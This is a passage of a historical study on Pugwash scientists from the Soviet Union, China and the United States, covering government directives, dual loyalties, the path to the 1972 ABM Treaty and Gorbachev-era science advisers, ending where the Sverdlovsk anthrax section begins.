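The first conference's statement was close to the Soviet position on nuclear testing, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, saw a use for it. He pointed out to the Central Committee that a growing international movement of scientists wanted a test ban, and that scientists' views carried weight with the public. On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee decided that Soviet newspapers would cover Pugwash extensively, that the country would hold its own large conference against nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet participants would use their new Western contacts to promote it.

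By 13 August the organizers, on the party's orders, had collected 198 scientists' signatures for a statement supporting the latest Soviet proposal, a testing halt without inspections. Three days later Topchiev in *Pravda* and Skobel'tsyn in *Izvestiia* published almost identical articles on the Pugwash meeting. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow. Nikolai Semenov, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry the year before, told them that the government "stands on the same point of view as we do". The gathering's resolution appealed for peace but also mentioned the country's recent missile tests as a warning.

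Many of the signatories may still have meant what they signed, because scientists had helped shape the party's position. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist in the weapons programme, helped initiate the unilateral halt to nuclear testing that the Soviet Union announced in March 1958.

The second conference met at Lac Beauport, near Quebec, in the spring of 1958. The Academy's Presidium gave the Soviet delegation twelve pages of directives, meant to cover almost every turn the discussion might take. The delegates' main task was to "mobilize scientists to fight" for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests. They were to open with a statement linking Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous October, to a choice between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war.

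The directives also covered scientific questions. The delegates were to stress that fallout from weapons tests could cause cancer and genetic damage, and to maintain that civilian nuclear installations "do not constitute a danger". Soviet research on low doses of radiation had barely begun, so nobody in the delegation had good grounds for such confidence. Foreigners might still have taken the view of radiation given by one delegate, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin, as an expert's independent opinion. The Soviet authorities had tried to settle both technical and political positions before Lac Beauport, although organizers often hope that rivals will speak more freely on technical matters.

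Lüscher found similar directives for later meetings. Petrova (2025) studied the 1960 Moscow conference as cultural diplomacy in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*. She likewise found that the delegation's arguments fully matched the party's guidelines.

| Conference | What the authorities asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lac Beauport, spring 1958 | Press for a ban on weapons and tests; link Sputnik to the danger of war | Topchiev welcomed an American idea for private talks on disarmament |
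| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | Condemn American and British actions in the Middle East; advertise Soviet science | Participants argued over the closing declaration, and Topchiev reported that the Soviet view had prevailed |
| Baden, near Vienna, summer 1959 | Insist on an immediate and permanent end to all tests; rebut Western doubts about whether anyone could monitor a ban | "Very heated" sessions and mutual accusations, according to Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general of Pugwash |
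| Moscow, late 1960 | Argue for complete disarmament and an end to testing | Soviet and American delegates quarrelled, then held a separate two-country meeting |

The instruction for Baden limited discussion of the question where free technical exchange would have been most useful. American officials would not accept a ban without inspections, and Soviet officials would not allow inspections on their territory. Scientists could have worked out together how well instruments would detect a hidden test, but the Soviet delegates arrived with orders to call doubts about detection unjustified.

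The Soviet delegates' closeness to power also gave them no say over what their government did next. On 30 September 1958, ten days after the Vienna meeting closed, Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing after a unilateral halt.

### Dual loyalties

Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who attended Pugwash meetings, recalled in his memoirs that Soviet delegates always spoke for their government, while Western scientists could say what they thought. He did not mind, because the delegates were close to the Soviet leadership and he could reach it through them. Lüscher thinks Weisskopf underestimated them, and describes Soviet scientists as having at least two loyalties that coexisted uneasily, one to the party and state and one to an international community of scientists.

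His best evidence is what Topchiev did after Lac Beauport. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born American physicist, had proposed there that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. In June 1958 Topchiev put the proposal to Khrushchev, with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavskii, the minister in charge of it. They attached a memorandum on subjects from troop cuts to trade and used it to ask for a relaxation of East–West relations and a freer movement of ideas and people. On 17 June the Presidium of the Central Committee agreed and told them to prepare the visit.

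The meeting did not take place that year. Szilárd raised the idea again, and in August 1960 Topchiev wrote to him that the Academy would host it. The meeting was held after the Moscow conference and became the first session of a standing Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which later took up the argument over missile defence.

The idea had gone from an American physicist to the top of the Soviet state in about ten weeks, as the access view would predict. Someone who holds the influence view could reply that the leadership already wanted more contact with American scientists and lost nothing by saying yes. The papers support both readings. They show that Topchiev decided for himself what to take to the leadership and whom to recruit as allies, but they do not show him opposing the party.

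Topchiev used the same judgment in deciding what to keep from others. In September 1959 Szilárd sent Khrushchev a letter enclosing a conference paper that argued a balance of terror could keep the peace, a view the Soviet Union officially rejected. Topchiev passed the paper to the Central Committee, warning that it amounted to a "cynical price list of cities" for mutual destruction. He advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union, explaining that editors would have to attack it and that this would damage relations with a Pugwash colleague. Khrushchev did not answer the letter.

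Topchiev had to convince his foreign colleagues that he had influence in Moscow, while also showing Moscow that he was obedient. When he read out a telegram of greeting from Khrushchev at Kitzbühel, some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev later told the Academy that his delegation had persuaded them to see the telegram instead as "colorful evidence" of Soviet scientists' influence on the government.

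These reports are weaker evidence of obedience than they seem, because delegates who wanted permission to travel again had reason to write that they had followed their directives. After the Moscow conference, the public statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", while the Soviet delegates' internal report described arguments with the Americans from the start and called the biochemist Paul Doty a repeated provoker. The public statement may exaggerate the harmony, and the internal report may exaggerate the conflict. Almost no record survives of what people said at meals or on walks, where a delegate could most easily have departed from the directives.

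### Vladimir Pavlichenko and the intelligence services

Vladimir Pavlichenko, a non-scientist, joined the delegation in 1957 and 1958 as a translator and Topchiev's aide. Lüscher writes that Pavlichenko was also monitoring the 1957 meeting for the KGB, and elsewhere calls him an informant. Lüscher cites two earlier authors for this, Bernd Kubbig and Lawrence Wittner, but no KGB document.

Pavlichenko certainly belonged to the delegation and helped present Pugwash to Soviet readers, co-writing three books on it between 1960 and 1967. Specialists agree that he worked for the KGB, but this report relies on secondary accounts for that claim. His rank, the contents of any reports he made, and whether other delegates also reported to the KGB remain unknown.

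A monitor could have affected the meeting even if he never wrote a report. Delegates who suspected that a colleague reported to the security service would have been careful in front of him, and perhaps freer when he was out of the room. He may have been there more to watch the Soviet scientists than the foreigners, since Topchiev was already giving the Academy full reports on what the foreigners said.

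The American group had a similar worry about its own side. When the *New York Times* exposed the CIA's secret funding of private organizations in 1967, Bernard Feld, the physicist who ran the American Pugwash group, told colleagues that the foundations the CIA had used as fronts were among those that had refused to give Pugwash money. A colleague recalled that the group had once turned down a proposed participant because he was said to live entirely on CIA funds. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who had helped to found Pugwash, was less sure about one grant, perhaps $3,500 from a charity called the Kaplan Fund, and said only that it might have predated the fund's work for the CIA. These accounts, all from the Americans' own letters, make CIA control of the group unlikely, but an outsider in 1967 would have had to take their word for it, much as Americans had to take Topchiev's.

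### Zhou Peiyuan and China's withdrawal

China's early participation in Pugwash depended almost entirely on Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University. He was the only Chinese participant at Lac Beauport and Baden, and he led the delegation to Moscow in 1960. According to Barrett, officials responsible for foreign relations selected him, prepared him for each conference and debriefed him afterwards.

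In *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022), Barrett describes a system in which policymakers expected scientists to act as agents of the state abroad. Senior officials could usually shape the scientists' encounters there, but the scientists conducted them, often far from home, and so had some room to decide what to say and how to report it.

The Chinese authorities used their control mainly to decide whether anyone went. By September 1960, officials in Beijing had concluded that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash, and that China could not influence it as it could other international bodies. Zhou wrote in support of this view in October, though Barrett suspects he was responding more to the political mood than expressing his own beliefs. China still sent a delegation to the Moscow conference that November, largely to keep up the appearance of friendship with the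 Soviet Union, though that friendship was already fading. It did not send a delegation to another Pugwash conference until 1985.

Foreign scientists spent much of that time trying to bring their Chinese colleagues back. In 1965 the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, who had friends in both China and Ghana, sounded out the Chinese ambassador in Ghana about a small meeting there. She and her American colleagues were willing to leave the name Pugwash off it. The ambassador was noncommittal. Ghana's president was in favour, but a coup overthrew him in February 1966, before the meeting could take place. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed anyway. Officials would have recognized the organizers, who also wanted to discuss Vietnam and China's new atomic bomb.

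Hodgkin wrote to Zhou again in February 1977, a few months after Mao's death, encouraging him to attend that year's conference. Zhou replied that educational work left him "no possibility to go abroad this year". Barrett notes that any letter from abroad would have passed through official hands, and the reply reads like an official one. By the following year Zhou was leading an educational delegation to Washington. In 1985, aged over eighty, he led the Chinese delegation back to Pugwash, and he later helped organize its 1991 conference in Beijing.

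As far as Barrett can tell, Zhou stayed interested in Pugwash during the gap, but his interest did not decide whether he took part. Organizers could do little with a good personal relationship while his government had no use for the forum, but they could maintain it, and it was still there when the policy changed.

### Sakharov's letters

Sakharov, whose initiative helped bring about the test halt of 1958, later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident. He wrote to the Pugwash conferences in 1975 and again, from internal exile, in 1982. He wrote the second letter for an anniversary meeting in Canada, but it reached the West only months after the meeting, according to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a July 2026 conference paper. In that letter he called the Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine" and argued that this made the forum less valuable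 for discussing international security.

He blamed the Soviet side but also Pugwash, which he said had failed to confront the invasion of Afghanistan, the repression in Poland and the closed nature of Soviet society. He asked Pugwash to apply equal standards to both superpowers and to defend persecuted scientists.

Sakharov knew the Soviet scientific establishment from the inside, and his description fits the directives that historians have since read. But he wrote as a victim of that establishment, and he could judge the delegates' public conduct better than what they told foreigners in private. The party controlled who joined the delegation, so Sakharov, the Soviet physicist who spoke most freely about nuclear weapons, could not attend.

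### What contact cost the Western participants

Eaton paid for the first two conferences in full, and his staff typed papers and kept the minutes. He also praised Khrushchev in public, likened the FBI to the Gestapo and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet Union in 1960. American newspapers treated the conferences as his. In September 1960 a news agency quoted him on the next session of "his" conference, and the three American members of the Continuing Committee lost patience. They published a letter explaining that Eaton had never decided what the conferences discussed and could in future attend only as a guest (Sachse 2020, *Patronage Impossible*).

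Breaking with Eaton made the conferences harder to fund and organize. The 1959 Baden conference, which the organizers held without his money or his office, was poorly organized. In 1963 the American group approached about thirty foundations, and Feld counted fifteen of them as "flops". The break made Pugwash look more independent in Washington, but it hurt Pugwash's reputation in Beijing, where officials had liked Eaton's politics. In 1962 they cited the Americans' efforts to distance themselves from him as evidence of "reactionary" American influence over the conferences.

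The fiercest attack came from the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which published a staff analysis of the conferences in May 1961. Senator Thomas Dodd, who drove the analysis, presented Pugwash as a Soviet propaganda tool and the American participants as dupes. In the staff's view, scientists from the free world had sometimes argued strongly but had been no match for their Communist counterparts, who were bound by rigid dogma. Rubinson notes that the analysis's sources were favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*.

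The archives have since confirmed part of the charge. The Soviet delegates had detailed instructions, and their government planned to use the meetings for propaganda. But the staff had no evidence that the Americans were being fooled, and the Soviet reports suggest they were not, since the delegation complained to Moscow about Paul Doty.

The analysis did little immediate harm. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended Pugwash meetings and valued the Soviet contacts he made there. The group's influence in Washington peaked with the test ban treaty of 1963 and declined under Lyndon Johnson. In September 1964 Wiesner and Doty cabled from a conference in Czechoslovakia to request a presidential greeting like those Kennedy had sent, but the White House refused. A State Department official had warned that a message might hurt Johnson in an election year "because of congressional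 criticisms of Pugwashery". Rubinson found no mention of Pugwash in the Congressional Record for 1963 or 1964, so Congress was apparently not criticizing the group at the time. Johnson remained wary of Dodd in particular, and said he would be "destroyed" if the senator ever accused him of being soft on communism.

Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, called the results of the Czechoslovak conference a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policy. The Continuing Committee had announced there that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Some American participants answered that the plan had little support at home either. Alvin Weinberg, a prominent physicist, advised Feld to take the complaint seriously, because at one conference the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their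 wording".

Feld told Rabinowitch that at the next conference, in Venice in 1965, he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, because he felt that people in Washington regarded the meeting as a test. His government's displeasure changed what he said to foreigners, even though he had no directives and risked losing only official goodwill and perhaps money.

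### How far instructions predicted conduct

From 1957 to 1960, the directives are a good guide to what Soviet delegates said in formal sessions, signed, and published at home. Lüscher describes no case in which a delegate openly contradicted them. They predict less well what a delegate did with an idea after hearing it. A reader of the twelve pages of directives for Lac Beauport would have predicted Topchiev's speeches, but not that he would take Szilárd's proposal to Khrushchev with the support of the head of the atomic programme.

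American participants worked under a lighter form of the same pressure. British diplomats learned in 1965 that the State Department "discreetly" briefed the Americans before conferences but sent no representative, so that it could disown the results. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, recall that in the early 1960s the department also barred advisers to the US arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The Americans could ignore official advice at much less risk than the Soviets could, and the State Department's irritation suggests they often did. By the late 1960s many Western participants were attacking American policy in Vietnam, while the Pugwash records contain nothing comparable from the Soviet side.

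Soviet control of its Pugwash group seems to have loosened in the mid-1960s. Topchiev died in December 1962, and the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov took over the group in 1964. By then the test ban treaty had removed the most heated subject from the agenda. Lüscher writes that the Soviet participants increasingly found ways to set their own agendas, but his study stops in 1960 and he gives this as an outlook rather than a finding. After the Venice conference, Feld remarked that its statements had caused problems for the Soviet scientists too, which suggests they were no longer simply reciting a position.

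The loosening had limits. In 1972, fifteen years after Pugwash began, Millionshchikov was still writing to the Academy's leaders to justify government support for it. When China invaded Vietnam in February 1979, the chair of the Soviet Pugwash committee, Moisei Markov, urged the organization to appeal to the Chinese government and added that the ideology of China's leaders "utterly contradicts" the goals of Pugwash. The organization's officers, wary of being used in the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, instead proposed a meeting of scientists from the countries involved.

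## Whether the talks changed policy at home: missile defence and Gorbachev's science advisers

In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defences against ballistic missiles would make both countries less safe. The Soviet scientists did not accept this at first. Eight years later their government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which barred both sides from defending their whole territory. This is the standard example of state-linked experts bringing a foreign idea into their own government's policy, but the evidence for their influence gets weaker at each step from the meetings to the treaty.

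### The case against missile defence

The American argument had two parts, one of which was about the arms race. If one country builds a missile defence, the other's simplest and cheapest reply is to add warheads until it can overwhelm that defence. Both countries then spend more without becoming safer.

The other part was that defences give each government a reason to strike first in a crisis, and each knows that the other has one too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. The defence does little against a surprise attack, since 800 warheads would still arrive. But if those 800 destroyed 800 of the victim's warheads on the ground, the attacker's defence could stop the remaining 200. Without defences, even a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities, so neither side would gain by striking first.

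American intelligence analysts expected Soviet planners to see the same advantage. In an estimate from the early 1980s, which Pavel Podvig quotes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), the analysts judged that the Soviets would probably doubt their defences against a full American attack, but would value them much more against retaliation already weakened by a Soviet first strike.

The argument about crises appeals only to people who want nuclear weapons for deterrence. In the early 1960s the Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming, and a missile defence that weakened American retaliation suited that plan. So the American scientists were asking their Soviet colleagues to reject part of Soviet military thinking.

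The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. Two years later the governments cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### From an American idea to a Soviet position

In a 2022 study of Pugwash and the treaty, Rani Martin divides the case for Track II into six claims and rates how well this history supports each one.

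| Claim | Evidence from the missile defence case |
|---|---|
| Participants come up with new solutions | No positive evidence |
| Participants change their policy preferences | Strong |
| They would not have changed them without the talks | Weak |
| They pass ideas to their governments, and policy changes | Weak |
| Talks share information and build relationships, so each side is surer that the other will keep an agreement | None on information; strong on relationships |
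| Participants advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak |

The first grade is low because the Americans had already developed the argument at home. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recalled in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that they presented it to the Soviet scientists at meetings in 1964, along with a proposal for a treaty. The accounts agree on this step.

They also agree that the Soviet side resisted. Evangelista and colleagues write that the Soviet participants did not initially accept the logic of mutual deterrence, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The clearest case is Mikhail Millionshchikov, the new head of the Soviet Pugwash group. He seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964, though sources on his views differ. Later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him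 before and after the change thought the meetings had caused it. Von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, then helped persuade their government.

Those two witnesses were Americans recalling the success of an American argument. The notes to *The paradox of state strength* cite interviews with Paul Doty, Jack Ruina and Jeremy Stone, all Americans active in these exchanges, conducted between 1988 and 1993, about 25 years after the event. Little survives of what the Soviet scientists themselves thought, but some of the evidence comes from their side. In 1983 a committee of the Soviet Academy of Sciences wrote to American colleagues and recalled that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defence was futile. The committee wanted the Americans' help and had reason to be gracious, but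 it did not need to invent this. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a military official in the same delegation argued against them. Such an open split would have been hard to imagine under the detailed directives of the late 1950s. Martin's grade of "strong" seems fair.

Much of the persuading happened during private visits and in the smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of the annual conferences. Evangelista's research suggests that the conferences alone would not have provided enough contact, but they had created the personal networks that made the smaller meetings possible.

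It is harder to show that the Soviet scientists needed the talks to change their minds. They could read American journals, although these discussed missile defence mainly as a problem for American security. Evangelista found Soviet citizens who had never attended Pugwash but came to oppose missile defence by thinking about it themselves and reading American arguments. He describes them as unusually independent and critical, so they may be weak evidence about the senior scientists whom the party sent abroad and listened to.

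The evidence is weakest for the next step, from the scientists to the leadership. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional connections to party leader Leonid Brezhnev, prime minister Aleksei Kosygin and the government's commission on arms control, but there is very little evidence that any of them appealed to these leaders directly. The signs that the American argument reached the leadership are indirect. Political leaders noticed the quarrel within the delegation in 1967, and Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. Evangelista also suggests that a KGB agent in the Soviet group could have reported on the discussions to the top leadership. If so, the surveillance that made the delegates cautious also brought the American argument to people who might never have read a scientist's paper.

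The physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled that the idea of limiting missile defences "caught hold a little bit in both governments" before Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, raised it with Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Gell-Mann dates the 1967 summit to 1965, so his memory is not reliable on the order of events. His account shows that Soviet leaders were hearing the argument from American officials as well as from their own scientists.

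Historians disagree about how strong this evidence is. Kubbig (1998), in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, used sources that no one had systematically evaluated and concluded that the Americans had brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". Millionshchikov made a similar claim for the conferences when he asked for continued government support in 1972. His report, which Evangelista (2023) reproduces in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, credits Pugwash proposals with six treaties, including the new one on missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987) explains that such lists prove little because participants had discussed so many proposals that almost any idea behind a treaty appears in some earlier Pugwash report.

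The scientists came to trust one another, but Martin finds no sign that their trust made officials more confident the other government would keep an agreement. Neither government is known to have used the conferences to share information about its missile defence plans.

### Other explanations for the treaty

Brezhnev and Kosygin had several reasons to sign that had nothing to do with Pugwash. Both wanted an arms control success with the United States. Evangelista, who thinks the scientists mattered, also lists the rough equality between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race, and a fear of war that went back to the Second World War. Soviet strategy was also moving away from striking first and towards deterrence during the 1960s. Much of the push for this change came from the military, although the president of the Academy argued for deterrence at one key meeting.

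Soviet officials did explain their position to the Americans in terms of strategic stability, the argument the scientists had made. They may have believed that argument, or they may have used the Americans' language to show they were ready to negotiate.

Martin thinks the answer depends on what Soviet leaders believed about their own technology. If all their technical advisers had concluded that missile defence would not work, the leaders gave up nothing of value by signing and would probably have signed anyway. If some advisers were still optimistic, as Evangelista believes, a desire for good relations would hardly have been enough to make the leaders give up the systems, and the scientists' warnings would have been crucial. Martin considers the two possibilities about equally likely.

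Even if the odds on this point are even, the chance that the talks produced the treaty is lower, because the earlier steps are also uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that the Soviet scientists would not have changed their minds without the talks, an 80% chance that their advice then reached the leaders, and a 50% chance that the leaders needed it. The chance that the talks made the difference is then 32%. Martin calls the treaty a big win for Track II. A one-in-three chance of bringing about a major treaty would be a very good return on the cost of some conferences, but it is a weak basis for saying that Pugwash caused the treaty.

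The treaty itself also did less than its supporters had hoped. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing rapidly after 1972, and neither government had been close to building a defence against a full-scale attack. Martin thinks the main benefit was that the wider agreement that included the treaty, the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, made later negotiations easier.

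One objection is that Pugwash was picked as a case because it succeeded. A single success can still show how influence works, and Evangelista partly answered the objection in his larger study by comparing Soviet decisions across issues, including ones where scientists were absent or policy did not become more moderate. But all his cases come from one country. In 2019 the historian Lodovica Clavarino was still suggesting that research on Pugwash move on to its effect on states' military policies.

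### Velikhov, Sagdeev and the American physicists

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", was to include weapons in space. That year Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group chaired by von Hippel, answered that it had not. That November von Hippel and three colleagues went to Moscow.

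Their host was Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who had succeeded Artsimovich as head of the fusion programme and Millionshchikov as the Academy's vice president for applied physics and mathematics. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Space Research Institute, was one of his deputies on the new Committee of Soviet Scientists. Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to restart the old dialogue with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would try to convince Washington through American scientists. The Americans did not yet know that Velikhov was also one of the advisers to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became general secretary in March 1985.

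The group's influence is easiest to trace in a decision that predates Gorbachev. In August 1983 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons and presented a draft treaty on space weapons at the United Nations. Velikhov had discussed such a ban earlier that year with the American physicist Richard Garwin. Von Hippel says that these talks helped to persuade the Soviet government and that the draft drew substantially on a model treaty by Garwin and Kurt Gottfried of Cornell. Podvig, who is generally sceptical, also describes the measures as partly a reaction to scientists' efforts to ban the weapons. But the Soviet leaders did not need much persuading, because Moscow gave up little by adopting the measures and they drew attention to American plans for space.

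### Soviet policy on space-based defence

*Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) gives the scientists a large role in what followed. In 1983 Velikhov, an expert on high-power lasers, led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defences. The following year Sagdeev and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin led a report that urged an "asymmetric response", meaning cheap ways of defeating American defences rather than a Soviet copy of SDI. In September 1985 Gorbachev, whom Velikhov and Sagdeev had advised, told *Time* that ballistic missile defence was "sheer fantasy". Von Hippel writes that most of the Soviet programmes ended over the next two years.

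Podvig's account is more complicated. It draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the party secretary who oversaw the defence industry. The papers confirm that Velikhov's commission was sceptical and found that prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry pressed ahead anyway, and on 15 July 1985, eight weeks before the *Time* interview appeared, the party and government approved two large programmes, D-20 for ground-based defences and SK-1000 for weapons in space. Together they were to provide the technical basis for a layered defence by 1995, in case the country decided to build one.

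Podvig writes that concerns about such defences being destabilizing played "essentially no role" in the industry's plans, because the industry did not usually consider such questions. The Americans had spent the 1960s teaching this argument, but it had not reached the people who designed the weapons. The sceptics' reports may even have helped the industry, since they recommended further research.

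Evangelista's paradox of state strength implies that a centralized government carries out whatever its leader accepts. Podvig finds, however, that in 1985 the Soviet leadership could not resist the defence industry and had little confidence that it could control what the industry would deploy. Much of the package was older projects under a new label, which gave the ministries a better claim to funding.

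Soviet policy changed only after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the summit, the Politburo still asked for faster work on countermeasures. The treatment of Skif-DM, a mock-up of a space-based laser weapon, shows the change. In 1985 its builders had orders to hurry. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests, and that May the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, which probably spared the Soviet Union embarrassment. By September 1987 all work on its successor had stopped.

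The new policy closely resembled what Sagdeev and Kokoshin had recommended. It relied on decoys, faster-burning rocket engines, missiles that rotated to reduce heating by lasers, and weapons to attack American satellites. But missile designers had started some of these projects by 1984, so the resemblance does not prove that the policy came from the scientists. Podvig argues that the leaders chose these countermeasures because they looked cheap and feasible, and because the revived negotiations gave them a reason to prefer them. On this evidence, the scientists helped Gorbachev defend a choice, but they did not win the argument in 1985, when they first had the chance.

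There was also the question of whether to make cuts in nuclear weapons depend on limits to SDI, as Gorbachev had done at Reykjavik. He gave up this condition in 1987, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Several people have a claim to have changed his mind:

- Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, had argued in Moscow in April 1985 that political support for Star Wars would disappear once disarmament was under way.
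- Andrei Sakharov, just back from seven years of exile, publicly made a similar case. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* notes that the Soviet leadership endorsed his view two weeks later.
- Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser to Gorbachev, recommended the change in a memo in February 1987.

The Federation of American Scientists announced that October that its approach had succeeded, citing a television report about an unnamed Soviet official and a speech by the Soviet foreign minister. Podvig credits the countermeasures, which assured the military that it could accept cuts even if SDI went ahead. It is impossible to tell from the timing whose advice made a difference, because so many people were giving the same advice.

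### The halt to nuclear testing

On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States did the same. The United States kept testing, but he extended the halt repeatedly, until February 1987. Evangelista counts testing among the issues on which scientists had "considerable success" with Soviet policy.

The scientists' influence is easier to see in what happened after the announcement than in the decision itself. In von Hippel's account, the committee was supporting an initiative that Gorbachev had already taken, presumably with the test halt of 1958 to 1961 in mind. Velikhov let a private American group set up seismic instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. When he briefed the Politburo, many members disliked the idea, and Gorbachev asked him whether the project should go ahead. Velikhov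 later told von Hippel that he had replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" Velikhov is the only source for this story, and it makes him look good, but the Americans were certainly there, and it is hard to see who else could have arranged it.

Von Hippel acknowledges that he knew Soviet reformers were using him to provide foreign support for their own proposals. In February 1987 he spoke at a Moscow forum with Gorbachev in the audience. On the way there, Kokoshin made sure that the speech would mention "nonoffensive defence", the idea of reshaping armies so that they could defend territory but not easily invade. That autumn Kokoshin urged him and three West European analysts to write to Gorbachev about the idea, and Gorbachev replied that his own thinking was much the same. In September 1988 an American group suggested withdrawing 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, and in December Gorbachev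 announced that 5,000 would leave.

Western ideas probably helped to shape the policy, since Kokoshin had taken part in Pugwash workshops on it. But by the time the foreigners wrote to Gorbachev, they were strengthening one side of an existing Soviet argument. An official who distrusted the reformers could have called this foreign influence work, although the foreigners signed the letter and later published it. An American hawk could have said that Moscow was using von Hippel as a mouthpiece.

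### Whether closeness to the state made them effective

Unlike an independent scientist, Velikhov could get American seismologists to a secret test site, because he was a vice president of the Academy and Gorbachev listened to him.

The older Soviet Pugwash group shows that such a position was not enough. Moisei Markov, who led it in the 1970s and 1980s with Vladimir Pavlichenko as secretary, also depended on the Academy and the party, but many Western members thought the Soviet side treated his post as a sinecure. Markov resigned in 1987, aged 80, and Vitalii Goldansky of Velikhov's committee took over. A senior American said that Pugwash had an opportunity "after some dormancy because the new Soviet group is alive". The newcomers had no more formal authority than Markov, but they had a patron who wanted a new policy and Western colleagues who found them worth talking to.

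Velikhov's committee could also contradict the government. In December 1987 Gorbachev said that Soviet instruments could detect nuclear weapons on ships without anyone going on board. Two months later, in a paper for a joint workshop in Florida, the committee said it had found no technical basis for the claim. In May 1988 Sagdeev signed a proposal with the Americans to ban nuclear reactors in orbit, and the Soviet builders of such reactors attacked it through the state news agency. A delegate under the 1958 directives could not have presented such a paper or signed such a proposal. This independence gave foreigners a reason to believe Velikhov's advice, which his access made useful to them.

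Sakharov, a dissident, had no access when he returned from exile. He gave the same advice about SDI as the insiders, and he was right on the merits. But he reappeared in public at a forum that Velikhov, an official scientist, had organized.

Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have comparable access to their leaders. He points out that Chinese and American experts are in contact much more often than Soviet and American experts were during the Cold War, so a meeting of arms control scientists no longer stands out.

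### Whether Americans changed their minds

In the 1960s, persuasion on missile defence went in only one direction. American scientists could change their position when the evidence changed, but this did not always reassure the Soviet side. In 1958 American, British and Soviet experts agreed in Geneva on a network of stations to monitor a test ban. When treaty negotiations opened that autumn, the Americans presented new data suggesting that the network would have to be larger. The Soviet side found it hard to believe that a government would change its position on such an important matter because of scientific findings alone.

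The Soviet scientists had little success persuading Americans in the 1980s. Velikhov's committee met people from every side of the debate over SDI, including Edward Teller, the programme's best-known scientific advocate. Von Hippel judged the committee's direct effect on that debate "negligible". The most successful exchange of ideas on SDI again began with an American, John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists. He proposed numerical limits on equipment in space, such as a maximum brightness for lasers, to settle which tests the 1972 treaty allowed. Both the Soviet government and Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser at the State Department, took up the idea.

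Soviet actions had more effect in Washington than Soviet arguments. American instruments in Kazakhstan weakened the claim that nobody could verify a test ban, and the House of Representatives called for a joint one-year halt to testing if Moscow accepted inspections on its territory. The Reagan administration opposed a halt, and so did its successor until 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and President George H. W. Bush decided not to veto a funding bill that restricted American tests.

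## Whether what they say can be checked: the Sverdlovsk anthrax talks and the seismic stations

In July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan, to check whether the Soviet Union had stopped testing, as it claimed. At the end of August, Soviet health officials in Moscow told Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, that infected meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union had stopped testing, but the story about the meat was false, and scientists did not publish proof of that until 1994. Americans heard both claims from friendly, well-informed people with close ties to the state, and could not tell from their manner which to believe.

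### The outbreak

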